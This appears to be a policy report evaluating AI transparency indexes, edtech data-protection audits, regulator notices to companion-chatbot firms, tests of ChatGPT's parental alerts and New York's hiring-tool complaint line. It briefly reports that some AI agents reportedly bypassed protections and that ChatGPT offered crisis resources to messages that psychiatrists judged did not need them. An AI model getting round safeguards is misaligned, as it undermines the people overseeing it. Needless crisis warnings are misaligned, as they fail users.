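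| | Foundation Model Transparency Index | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Risks considered, tests before release, whether outsiders can repeat the tests, outside evaluators, risk thresholds | Tests for dangerous capabilities, how hard testers tried to draw them out, trials of how far a model helps people do harm, outside review and testing, rewards for finding flaws |
| Complaints and whistleblowing | A way to send feedback and a summary of what users reported, a process for reporting flaws, disclosure of incidents, whistleblower protection | Openness and quality of the whistleblowing policy, treatment of people who spoke up |
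| Governance | Organisation chart, oversight mechanism, stages of release | Company structure and mandate, who owns and oversees risks |

Neither index covers the whole complaints process. The transparency index gives credit for a feedback channel, which can exist without anyone answering complaints. The AI Safety Index concentrates on employees, and none of its 37 indicators measures whether a parent or teacher can complain and get a reply.

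### Transparency scores

Wan and colleagues invited companies to report on their own practices, and seven did. The researchers compiled reports on the other six from public information, using AI agents to search for it, and manually checked everything the agents found. The December 2025 results cover models that have since been replaced, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

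The average score on the index was 40.7 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

Companies did better on risk assessment than on many other subjects, because most publish some tests of their models' risks. These tests are less useful to outsiders than they appear, because companies often said little about their methods or left out details needed to repeat the work. Only some companies let outsiders test a model before release, and none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. A model trained on the test questions can score well without being any better, so a supplier should not rely heavily on such results when it assesses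 its own product.

The total score is a poor guide to the three mechanisms because only about 15 of the 100 indicators bear on them directly. By comparison, 34 concern what goes into building a model, including its training data and computing power. Whistleblower protection and the water used in the final training run count for one point each. A developer could in theory miss all 15 and still score 85, more than twice the average.

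The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.7 in 2025, but the latest fall does not necessarily mean that companies became much less open. Stanford University (2025) points out that the latest edition was the first to change the indicators. The group of companies and the way the researchers gathered information also changed. In 2024 companies had to submit their own reports to take part. Mistral did so that year but not in 2025, and its score fell by 37 points.

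Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. This is firmer evidence than a lower average score, which could result from a change in the marking scheme.

### Safety grades

The Future of Life Institute's staff collected evidence for the summer 2026 index up to 3 June, from public documents, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven researchers and governance experts then graded each company from A to F in six areas, although not every reviewer graded every area. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so outsiders can't tell why a company received a C instead of a B.

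Anthropic came first overall with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The letter grades look more precise than the method supports. OpenAI's average of 2.28 is a C in the results table but a C+ in the text. The grades below are for the two areas most closely related to the three mechanisms. The institute's separate score for whistleblowing policies is also included.

| Company | Risk assessment | Governance and accountability | Whistleblowing policy, out of 10 |
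|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C- | 5.6 |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | 4.7 |
| xAI | D- | F | 1.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | 0.5 |
| Mistral | F | F | 0.5 |
| Z.ai | F | F | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek | F | F | 0.0 |

The reviewers found that no company had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model would help people cause harm. Almost none had an independent review of its safety tests. One reviewer thought the companies defined dangerous capabilities too narrowly and did not discuss how they chose which risks to assess.

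OpenAI was the only company to disclose when outside testing took place relative to its own use of a model. Outside testers finished only after the model had been widely used inside the company for a time, and the reviewers criticised the delay. A company that had not disclosed its timing would have avoided this criticism.

The whistleblowing score is the most detailed part of the index. The institute rated each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items, most of which it derived from international standards. Several resemble the steps of a good complaints route:

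- For confirming receipt of a report within seven days, OpenAI scored 10 and the other eight companies scored 0.
- For giving feedback within three months, OpenAI scored 10, Google 2 and the others 0.
- For an independent appeal, Google scored 5 and the others 0.
- For measuring whether the system works, and for having an outsider certify it, every company scored 0.

Some of the largest AI companies set no clear deadline in these documents for answering their own staff, so it is less surprising that a small education company sets none for parents.

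The order of the top three means little. Anthropic leads because the institute averages five groups of items, and Anthropic scored full marks in the small group on AI safety. Adding up the scores for all 29 items gives 170 for Anthropic, 169 for OpenAI and 171 for Google. A school trust that wanted deadlines would prefer OpenAI's policy to the other two.

A zero can also mean that the institute found no information. Anthropic scored 0 for feedback within three months, yet California law requires developers to send monthly updates to employees who report certain dangers. Anthropic's staff may therefore have a right that is not in the company's policy. Google has no public whistleblowing policy and earned much of its score from its survey answers. Z.ai returned the survey but skipped the whistleblowing questions.

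### Who can stop a release

Reviewers also read the developers' safety frameworks to find out who makes safety decisions. They found that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which body could halt a release without the executives' agreement. xAI had set risk thresholds but had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. A school could read a supplier's policy in the same way, checking what it leaves out, who can block a release and whether anyone can overrule that person.

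Old versions of a framework are useful too, because a company can rewrite the promises it publishes. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement.

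The institute looked at both companies' policies and how they had treated staff who raised concerns. Reviewers judged that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. Meta's written policy scored 4.7, not far behind the leaders, but the reviewers marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it. Auditors working inside organisations have found similar gaps between documents and practice.

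### How companies can answer back

Companies have more opportunity to contest a transparency score than a safety grade. For the first transparency index, in 2023, the researchers sent draft scores to all ten companies and invited rebuttals. Later editions involved longer discussions, in which companies could clarify their practices or publish new information. This makes the scores more accurate, but it also favours companies with staff to spare. Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more scored considerably higher.

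Companies can give their own account in the AI Safety Index's survey, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not return it. The index also records disputes over the evidence, such as Alibaba's and Z.ai's denials of American allegations that they have ties to the Chinese military.

A company could reasonably object to two of the indicators that count towards the index's grade for information sharing. One gives credit for answering the institute's own survey. The other gives credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company can refuse to sign that statement and still report risks openly, so the grade partly measures agreement with the institute.

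### Scoring countries

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, applies a similar method to governments. It examines how ready 24 countries are to govern advanced AI, using 22 indicators and public information up to 31 August 2026. Fewer than 30% of the countries, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

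This is weak evidence about disclosure rules. Incident reporting is only one of the 22 indicators, and "relatively stable" is a matter of judgement. The report includes a warning against treating its results as a ranking. Its contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, which have an interest in how governments regulate AI. One of its leaders, Yi Zeng, also sat on the panel for the AI Safety Index, so the two projects are not fully independent. The finding on incident reporting is plausible, but the report is too weak a basis for deciding which country has the best rules for suppliers.

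### What a high score is worth

Reading suppliers' documents works best for finding out what is missing. If a supplier's complaints page gives no deadline, anyone can quickly confirm that, and the supplier can quickly correct it. Checking whether a company keeps a promise to reply within five days is much harder. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also says it can struggle to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that merely discloses little.

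The AI Safety Index gives some idea of whether companies with better safety documents also have safer products in use, because it grades "current harms" separately, using safety tests of the models, recorded incidents and a few policies such as those on privacy and military use. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead in both risk assessment and current harms. Among the lower-ranked companies, the two grades do not follow this pattern. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud failed on risk assessment but got a C- for current harms, while Meta got a D+ for risk assessment and a D- for current harms. Nine companies are too few to settle the question, and the same panel awarded both sets of grades. The reviewers also stressed that serious harm in use, including alleged links between chatbots and suicides, occurred alongside strong results in safety tests.

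Scoring gives companies a reason to write more, and some of what they write will be useful. But a supplier can quickly raise its score by adding a paragraph on complaints, without hiring anyone to answer them. An index could instead give points for records, such as the number of complaints received and the share answered on time. Those figures can also be false, but a former employee or an unhappy customer may be able to prove it.

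A school that asks several suppliers the same questions should save a dated copy of each reply. A supplier can edit its web page at any time, and a school that complains a year later will want to quote the promise it relied on.

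## What audits and regulators' questions found

A school can save a copy of a supplier's promises but can't demand its record of what went wrong. Auditors can ask for that record, and some regulators can order a company to answer questions. A private institute has audited ten classroom platforms used in the UK. The UK's data protection regulator has audited 28 education technology companies and supervised ten model developers. Australia's online safety regulator has questioned four companies that run companion chatbots.

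These bodies looked for risk assessments, ways of reporting problems and people responsible for safety, so their findings are relevant to much of what the Department for Education wants. None of them set out to check the department's standards.

### Ten classroom platforms

The EDDS Institute audited ten widely used education technology ("edtech") platforms between September and December 2025 and sent its findings to the House of Commons Education Committee in May 2026. Its auditors read each company's documents, inspected the technology, walked through the product and assessed the organisation behind it. They then compared the claims in the documents with what they had seen.

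The institute grades eight areas, including cybersecurity, safeguarding and AI. Good security can't make up for poor safeguarding. If a company restricts the auditors' access, they treat that as a risk in itself. Otherwise, a company could improve its result by hiding its worst records. Each audit ends in a pass, a conditional pass or a fail.

Companies typically offered policies and statements as evidence of compliance but could not show working controls to match. In several cases the DPIA was missing or incomplete, nobody was clearly responsible for data, or the company had little evidence that anyone had tested its security. Safeguarding controls were sometimes weak or undocumented, and rules for AI features were often underdeveloped or absent. These auditors would give a supplier little credit for a written rule that its maths tutor sends alerts within ten minutes unless the supplier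 could show them an alert arriving.

The evidence includes scorecards for two anonymous companies. Vendor A makes maths and spelling games for children aged about 5 to 14. Vendor B's platform holds records of young children's attendance, development and safeguarding, and uses AI to summarise them.

| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational governance | Moderate | Strong |
| Legal compliance | Strong | Strong |
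| Data governance and privacy | Strong | Moderate |
| Cybersecurity | Strong | Strong |
| AI governance | Moderate | Moderate |
| Safeguarding and wellbeing | Strong | Moderate to high |
| Operational maturity | Moderate | Moderate |
| Transparency and accountability | Moderate | Moderate |
| Some of the weaknesses listed | Incomplete DPIA, few documented attempts to break into its systems, oversight not fully independent | Incomplete DPIA, AI-written interpretations of children's behaviour, single-factor login |

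Vendor A got "strong" for both legal compliance and privacy despite an incomplete DPIA, which is generous for a method that is supposed to require evidence. Its "strong" for safeguarding carries the note "low interaction risk", so the grade may reflect the low risk of a spelling game rather than how well the company protects children. Vendor B's "moderate to high" could mean fairly good safeguards or fairly high risk. The institute wants schools to use such labels to compare products, but schools would need clearer grades to do that.

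Both companies also received a "strong" rating for cybersecurity, although the institute lists poor evidence of security testing among its main concerns. Two examples can't represent all ten platforms, but they suggest the results are more mixed than the summary implies.

The evidence includes no counts, so "several cases" could mean three platforms or eight. If three of the ten had no proper DPIA, the true share across the market could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, even if the institute had picked the ten at random. It doesn't explain how it picked them. The companies are anonymous, so outsiders can't check the findings against a particular product. The institute told MPs that a consolidated report was forthcoming and that they could have the underlying evidence on request.

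The institute also stands to gain from its main recommendation, more independent auditing. In the same month, it launched an audit and certification service for edtech companies with an American-based industry group, as announced in A4L Community's *A4L partners with EDDS Institute to launch GESS auditing scheme* (2026). This doesn't justify dismissing what its auditors saw, but the findings would be more convincing if an organization that doesn't sell audits had found much the same.

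### Twenty-eight companies that hold pupils' data

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published *Edtech examined* on 24 June 2026. The report covers audits of 28 edtech companies during 2024 and 2025. Their products include pupil record systems, safeguarding tools, learning platforms and classroom apps.

Many pupils use these products. Turner reports in *ICO Finds Widespread Failings in How Edtech Firms Handle Children's Data* that, by the companies' own estimates, the suppliers of learning and behaviour systems together served over 70% of UK schools, and the suppliers of safeguarding and data integration systems served over 90%.

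The figures below come from Leiu, in *ICO spotlight on Edtech*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon.

| What the auditors looked for | Companies that fell short |
|---|---|
| A full record of how the company uses personal data | Almost 90% |
| Privacy information that explains what the product does with children's data | About 80% |
| Evidence that children's privacy shaped product decisions | Nearly 80% |
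| Correct records and reports of data breaches | Over 70% |
| Sufficiently detailed contracts with schools | About 70% |
| Proper oversight of DPIAs | About 70% |
| Clear and justified limits on how long to keep data | About 70% |
| Meaningful checks on companies that process data for the supplier | About half |
| Any DPIA at all | Over 40% |

Each of the 28 companies counts for 3.6 percentage points, so "about 70%" and "over 70%" may differ by a single company. The order of the middle rows therefore means little.

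According to Leiu, over 40% of companies had never carried out a DPIA, while around 80% had DPIAs that lacked detail. These can't be two separate groups of the same 28 companies, because they add up to more than 100%. The number of companies with a sufficiently detailed DPIA was poor either way, at about six if the 80% includes companies with no DPIA, or about three if it covers only companies that had one.

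Many of the missing assessments may have been left undone because companies sincerely believed they were the school's job. Under data protection law, the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, must carry out a DPIA. A processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. Most of the companies saw themselves as processors working for schools, but almost 70% were also controllers for some purposes without realising it. For example, they had used pupils' data to develop products, produce analytics or train AI, and one had sold anonymised pupil profiles to education researchers.

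### Breaches, contracts and AI training

The audits looked at how companies report data breaches, which is similar to an escalation route. Since 2018, the law has required a processor to tell the school about every breach of personal data without undue delay, but companies repeatedly thought they had to report only the serious ones. If a supplier doesn't report breaches it considers minor, the school can't judge them for itself. Companies misunderstood this duty even though it is law, so they are unlikely to handle safety complaints much better when only guidance asks them to have a procedure.

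The auditors also found that about half the companies had not properly checked the subcontractors that processed data for them, and that some subcontractors' terms allowed them to keep children's data to train AI. A supplier that has not read its subcontractors' terms cannot reliably tell a school how children's data may be used.

Information security was generally good. Some products let schools decide which data to collect and how long to keep it, and one company tested new features on synthetic data instead of real pupil records. These practices are worth copying because they protect pupils even if nobody reads the privacy notice.

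### How far the school audits can be trusted

The ICO left generative AI assistants out of these audits, so the findings do not show how well the supplier of a classroom chatbot assesses its risks. Some of the companies had added AI functions without adequate safeguards, but the ICO did not examine how a chatbot responds to a distressed child. Turner notes that the regulator had received no evidence of actual harm to children. The audits took place before the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 came into force, and each covered a company at a single point in time.

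Mills & Reeve's *Edtech* (2026) describes the sample as representative, which may be true of the range of products. But the companies had volunteered, and a company with something to hide is less likely to do that, so the rest of the market may well be worse. The Department for Education estimates that England has up to 1,200 edtech businesses, according to Schools Week's *Ed tech companies used pupil data without telling schools*, and the 28 in the sample are about 2% of that number. The suppliers' trade association also told the newspaper that the sample was relatively small, but it drew a more positive conclusion, pointing to the good practice the auditors had found.

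Schools can't use the results to choose a product, because the ICO does not name the companies. Each company received its own confidential report, according to Freeths' *The ICO's EdTech audit*. In June 2025 the regulator refused a request for the companies' names and the outcomes of its 2024 audits, as the ICO's *IC-393131-T1Y4* (2025) shows. Jen Persson, who runs the campaign group Defend Digital Me, told Schools Week that schools would be "none the wiser" about which products had broken the law.

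The secrecy probably helped persuade companies to agree to audits. Still, the ICO could have offered them confidentiality for a limited time and then named any that had not fixed serious faults. That would have given schools information they could act on without punishing companies merely for volunteering.

The auditors made 596 recommendations, or about 21 per company. The companies accepted 98% of them, but accepting a recommendation is only a promise to act on it. For up to a year, the ICO is asking the 12 companies whose data protection risks it considered highest for evidence that they have made the agreed changes. A further report on those 12 would be more informative than the acceptance rate. The findings will also inform a statutory code on the use of children's data in schools' digital systems.

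### Ten model developers under supervision

In 2025, the ICO set up a programme to supervise companies that train large general-purpose models. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the regulator chose 11 companies based on their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the UK market and their use of higher-risk training data. In October 2026, after what Stan describes as two years of scrutiny, the ICO announced that ten had changed how they handle personal data or had committed to do so. The ten are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, Stability AI, Cohere and DeepSeek.

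After a push from the ICO, major AI firms pledged changes that include clearer information for the public, better ways for people to exercise their data rights and tougher assessments of the developers' own safeguards. The ICO also wants developers to show that their safeguards "materially reduce risk" (Poireault, 2026, *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*). To do that, a developer would have to measure the effect of its safeguards rather than just have a policy, for example by comparing how often people can extract personal data from its model with a safeguard on and off.

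The announcement combines changes that companies have made with changes they have only promised, so it is hard to say how much supervision has achieved. The ICO says it is monitoring progress. It also thinks developers will struggle to obey UK data protection law while they train models as they do now, so the commitments do not show that the ten companies comply with it. The ICO has raised this difficulty with the government.

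The ICO paused its supervision of the eleventh company, Elon Musk's xAI, after opening a formal investigation into the company's chatbot, Grok, and the sexualised images and videos it could generate. Data protection law let the ICO investigate xAI, although Ofcom had decided not to.

The ICO has also said it will prioritise chatbots for role-play and companionship, and general-purpose chatbots that adapt to the user. It has asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about recent tests and uses of AI agents, some of which reportedly bypassed protections. A supplier that also sells in the EU will need to watch for differences between regulators. According to Jameson's *Mind the gap*, British and European guidance for developers of generative AI broadly agrees but differs on what developers must document. Ireland has a similar supervision programme, and the Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial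 Intelligence Innovation* (2026) covers its work on AI from 2021 to 2025, with a chapter on good documentation and common pitfalls.

### Four companies that had to answer

Australia's approach relates more directly to safety complaints. The government's Basic Online Safety Expectations set out reasonable steps that online services should take to keep Australians safe. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, can send a company a notice requiring it to explain how it meets them. The Expectations themselves are not enforceable, but a company that ignores a notice can face a civil penalty.

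On 16 October 2025 the regulator eSafety sent notices to Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi, whose chatbots act as friends, partners or fictional characters. It asked about age checks, staffing, the models behind each service, testing, checks on users' messages and chatbots' replies, and how the companies act on reports of harm. *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, published in March 2026, covers the companies' practices from 1 July to 30 September 2025.

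Relatively few children use these services. In the regulator's survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, 5% had ever used Character.AI and no more than 1% had used any of the others. But 79% had used an AI companion or a general assistant. Of those, 20% had asked one for advice about their mental health or wellbeing, so a chatbot used for homework could receive the same messages as a companion.

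| | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff responsible for safety | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Deliberately tried to make its models fail | All models | All models | Some models | Some models |
| Checked users' messages for self-harm | All models | Some models | No models | Half its models |
| Knew the error rates of its safety tools | Used other measures | Only as "high", "medium" or "low" | No | No, or no longer recorded them |
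| Confirmed user reports about self-harm in three months | 642 | 28 | No rule on self-harm | 2 |

Nomi had seven staff in total and said they spent some of their time on safety. That is understandable in a very small company, but someone still has to be responsible for handling reports of dangerous conversations, including at weekends. None of the four had robust age checks, so children could reach features meant for adults.

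The answers about error rates are the most useful for judging risk assessments. A company that doesn't know how often its self-harm filter fails can't estimate how many children the failures will affect. Character.AI reported measuring precision (the share of flagged messages that deserved a flag) and recall (the share of harmful messages that the tool caught). With recall and an estimate of how many users disclose self-harm, a supplier could do the calculation for the maths tutor. Chub AI had no error rate for any of its tools.

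The regulator also listed several AI safety frameworks and asked whether the companies used them. None did, although Character.AI said its work followed the same principles. All four relied on *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Chub AI said its tests had led to no changes during the period. That would be reasonable if the tests found no faults, but testing does little for users if nobody has to act on the faults it finds.

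### What user reports revealed

Character.AI confirmed about seven user reports a day about self-harm. Its numbers were much larger than those of the other three, but it also had far more users and staff who could confirm a report, so the numbers do not show that it was the most dangerous. The figures include only reports that each company accepted as breaches of its own terms, so a supplier with no rule against a harm can have no confirmed complaints about it. Chub AI's terms, for example, had no specific rule against encouraging self-harm.

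The companies also had weak procedures for passing on the most serious reports. Neither Chai nor Nomi told eSafety that it reported child sexual abuse material to the police or to the American centre that collects such reports. Nomi gave seven-day suspensions to people who repeatedly tried to generate this material, which eSafety did not consider appropriate. These failures came after the company knew about the problem, so a good complaints form would not have fixed them.

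Chai relied on an outside partner to host and run safety checks on one of its own models. The partner checked users' messages but not the model's replies. Chub AI used only models that members of online communities had adapted, though it had further adapted more than half of them itself. eSafety accepts that a company may not know what data went into someone else's model, but says the company can still filter users' messages and the chatbot's replies. This is close to the Department for Education's view that suppliers are responsible for the finished product.

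### What the companies changed

Some of the companies made large changes:

- Chub AI withdrew from Australia.
- Character.AI introduced age checks and ended open-ended chat for Australians under 18.
- Chai ended free access to its chatbots in Australia, began redirecting some harmful prompts and upgraded its system for user reports.
- Nomi reported improvements to its age checks and to its detection of self-harm and child sexual abuse material.

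The dates suggest that the notices did not cause all of these changes. Chub AI blocked Australian users on 1 October 2025, two weeks before the regulator sent its formal notice, although the two had already been in contact. Chai reported that it had ended free access as of 8 March 2026, the day before new rules on children's access to harmful material took effect. Those rules carry penalties of up to A$49.5 million per breach, which is probably a stronger incentive than having to answer the regulator's questions. The notices may have worked mainly as a warning that the regulator was about to enforce the new rules.

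Withdrawal may also protect fewer children than it seems to. Before Chub AI left Australia, it blocked some of its companions there with the message "Please use a VPN" (software that hides a person's location). A determined teenager could use one now that the whole service is blocked. Withdrawing a school product would work better, since the school controls the accounts and can choose another supplier.

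### Compelled answers and audits compared

eSafety did not run technical tests or otherwise check what the companies told it. A compelled answer is still the company's own account, like the self-declarations on suppliers' websites, but the regulator chooses the questions and the company can't leave out the awkward ones. Nobody would have learned from Nomi's marketing that it had no dedicated safety staff.

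Such admissions are probably the most reliable part of the Australian report, because a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing answer. Character.AI's statement that it checked users' messages on every model may well be true, but it deserves more caution because any company would want to say this.

The report's figures are also easy to misread because they are percentages of models, not of conversations. Nomi checked users' messages for self-harm on half its models, but not on its proprietary one. If most conversations ran on that model, Nomi checked fewer than half of all conversations.

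The report also gives conflicting figures for the share of Nomi's models that had no tools to catch self-harm in their output, 17% in one place and 83% in another. Nomi therefore checked either most of its models or only a small share. The regulator should correct this, because the figure is one of those that matter most to parents.

| | EDDS Institute | ICO's school audits | eSafety |
|---|---|---|---|
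| Coverage | 10 platforms | 28 companies | 4 companies |
| Could a company decline? | It could restrict access, but this counted against it | Yes | No |
| Did anyone check its answers? | Yes, against documents and the product | Yes, by audit | No |
| Did the public learn its name? | No | No | Yes |
| Were there numbers? | No counts | Mostly rounded percentages | Yes, some contradictory |

Both sets of British audits found that many suppliers' risk documents were missing or incomplete. They also found AI features that had been released before proper safeguards were in place, and the Australian answers suggest the same. One auditor's bias can't easily explain these findings, because a private institute, a data protection regulator and an online safety regulator had different interests and looked at different companies.

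The EDDS Institute and the ICO agree less about whether paperwork or practice is the bigger problem. The institute's main finding is that companies have policies without working controls. The ICO found almost the opposite in security, where companies often had sound controls but poor records. The institute's two scorecards fit the ICO's account better than the institute's own summary, because both show strong cybersecurity and incomplete DPIAs. A school should therefore ask for both the risk assessment and a demonstration of the controls, since the quality of one doesn't reliably indicate the quality of the other.

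Audits are better than questionnaires for finding out whether a control exists, but they are slow, and companies may agree to them only in return for secrecy. A regulator can send the same questions to a hundred suppliers and publish the answers with the suppliers' names. It could then audit a few at random, which would cost much less than auditing all of them and would give every supplier a good reason to answer accurately, since any of them might be checked.

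Some conflicting claims can be checked without an auditor. eSafety's report lists Chai among the companies that did not direct users to help when they mentioned self-harm. Elsewhere in the report, Chai says it switched such users to a different model that offered "resources and de-escalation". Anyone with an account could have tested this by sending a message about self-harm and reading the reply.

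## What happened when people used the complaint and alert routes

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, tested ChatGPT's safety alerts. Its testers posed as teenagers, wrote about suicide and self-harm, and checked whether the linked parent accounts received a warning. In New York, state auditors phoned in test complaints about hiring software to see where they ended up. Both groups knew how many attempts they had made, so they could work out how often the route failed, but each tested only one product or helpline. Most other evidence comes from single cases, which can show exactly where a complaint got stuck but not how many others got stuck there.

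### Parents waiting for an alert

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. On 18 August 2026 it announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of safeguards and settings for users aged 13 to 17. A parent who links their account to a teenager's can receive an email, text message or push notification when OpenAI's systems detect a high-risk situation. These alerts cover suicide, self-harm, violence and, since August, eating disorders.

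For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published in October, testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each one to a parent account before starting a conversation. They posed as four fictional teenagers: one who was suicidal, one who self-harmed and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under 5 minutes to 60 minutes, and all included explicit disclosures. OpenAI aims to send alerts within an hour, but none of the parent accounts received one.

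After seeing a draft, OpenAI replied that two accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can be sent. Common Sense Media checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stood by its interpretation but did not say how many accounts were in each group.

That number matters because a test on an account linked too recently doesn't measure how well OpenAI detects a crisis. The rule of three is too rough for so few tests, so the bounds below use the exact formula it approximates.

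| Accounts linked for long enough | 95% upper bound on the chance of an alert |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 12 | 22% |

If only one account had been linked for long enough, the test would show almost nothing about detection. If six had been, it would suggest that at least 61% of such conversations produce no alert, which is a very poor result for explicit disclosures. The testers also reused the same four characters, so the accounts were not fully independent and the true uncertainty is greater than the table shows.

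Because of the three-hour delay, a worried parent who links the accounts in the evening may get no alert about their child that evening, however well the detector works. OpenAI updated a help page to mention the delay after reviewing the draft.

### What the four alerts show

The testers did receive alerts on two accounts that they had used for weeks. Both were registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent.

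| | Before ChatGPT for Teens | After ChatGPT for Teens |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent by testers | 990 | 450 |
| Messages that psychiatrists judged to need crisis help | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts received | 2 | 2 |
| Timing | 3 hours and 3 days after the first crisis-level disclosure | Within the hour of testing on that topic |

A sensible system would group related messages rather than send a parent 541 emails about the same child, so four alerts for 792 serious messages is not a 99.5% failure rate. But a three-day delay is too long. The two later alerts did not show when the conversation had taken place, and OpenAI sent no more alerts while the testers kept writing about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders.

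Common Sense Media concludes that alerts seem to depend on a history of sensitive conversations rather than on the severity of a single disclosure. If so, a teenager who had used ChatGPT only for homework might not trigger an alert the first time they mentioned suicide. The results fit this explanation, but the accounts also differed in other ways. The two that produced alerts were paid and had been linked for weeks, while the new ones were free and some had been linked for less than three hours.

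A follow-up test could separate these explanations. Testers could create 40 accounts, half of them paid, and give half of the paid and half of the unpaid accounts several weeks of ordinary homework chats. They would link all 40 accounts a day before sending the same disclosure from each. If the accounts with homework histories produced no more alerts than the others, that kind of history would not be what triggers an alert.

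OpenAI could settle much of this without outside testing, because it knows how many alerts it sends and can check samples of conversations for missed alerts. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* pointed out in August that the company had not disclosed how long alerts take, how often its systems fail to send one or how many families have linked their accounts.

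### Teenagers whom the alerts cannot cover

A teenager can refuse to link accounts with a parent, or unlink them at any time, and the parent then gets no alerts. Teenagers can also register as adults. OpenAI says it can estimate a user's age from their behaviour, so testers registered accounts as 19-year-olds and wrote as younger teenagers. They sent about 1,000 different messages over seven days, and in some they said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teenage version.

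Schools have an advantage here because they can set up pupils' accounts and supply a safeguarding lead's contact details themselves. They still need to know how long an alert takes and how often it fails to arrive. If a new product has a delay like OpenAI's, a school that tests it on the first morning could get a misleading result, so the school should ask the supplier about delays before testing.

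ChatGPT's replies to the teenagers were better than its alerts to parents, but they were uneven. Child psychiatrists had judged that 201 of 390 different mental health messages needed a crisis response. After the launch, 94% of replies to those messages encouraged the teenager to speak to a trusted adult, up from 87%, but the share that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%. The new teenage settings may not have caused these changes, because the model may also have changed between the two rounds of testing. ChatGPT also offered crisis resources for 27 of 30 messages about ADHD that the psychiatrists thought did not need them.

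More than nine in ten of these replies therefore left it to a teenager in crisis to tell an adult, although the alerts exist for teenagers who won't. Common Sense Media says its tests of mental health apps designed for teenagers found that a similar disclosure led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. This suggests a much faster response is possible, at least for small, specialised services.

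### Twelve calls in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates software that scores, classifies or recommends job applicants. Employers that rely heavily enough on such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023, mainly by responding to complaints.

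The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published an audit of this system in December 2025. Auditors read the department's procedures and interviewed officials, but they also called 311, the city's general helpline, and posed as people with complaints about hiring tools. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) gives the results of the 12 test calls:

- 3 reached the DCWP.
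- 8 went to the state's Department of Labor, which does not enforce this law.
- 1 ended with advice to complain to the employer accused of breaking it.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives the same failure rate, 75%. With only twelve calls, the share that didn't reach the right department could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 95%.

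The city would have struggled to discover this from its own records. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that staff did not record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools. The department's complaint records also lacked information about what each complaint concerned and how staff had resolved it. Its website gave no explicit instructions for filing this kind of complaint.

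### Why so few people complained

The department received only two complaints about hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025. Most people with grounds for complaint probably never called, so a faulty helpline can't fully explain the low number. Applicants often don't know that software has screened them, as the journalist Hilke Schellmann explained in Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). They receive a rejection or no reply, and don't know why.

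DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page invites people to report employers that used a tool without meeting the law's requirements. Applicants can only do this if they know the employer used a tool, so an employer that breaks the law by not telling them also makes complaints less likely. *Null Compliance* (2024) examined 391 employers and found that 18 had posted audits and 13 had posted notices. Some of the others may not have used software the law covers, but an outsider had no easy way to tell.

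Suppose employers unlawfully use hiring tools on 1,000 applicants. If 10% of the applicants find out, 5% of those phone the city and 25% of the calls reach the right department, the department will receive about one complaint. The first two percentages are invented, but they show why the department can't infer much from a small number of complaints. They also show what would help most:

| Change | Complaints received per 1,000 affected applicants |
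|---|---|
| None | 1.25 |
| Every call reaches the right department | 5 |
| Every affected applicant learns about the tool | 12.5 |
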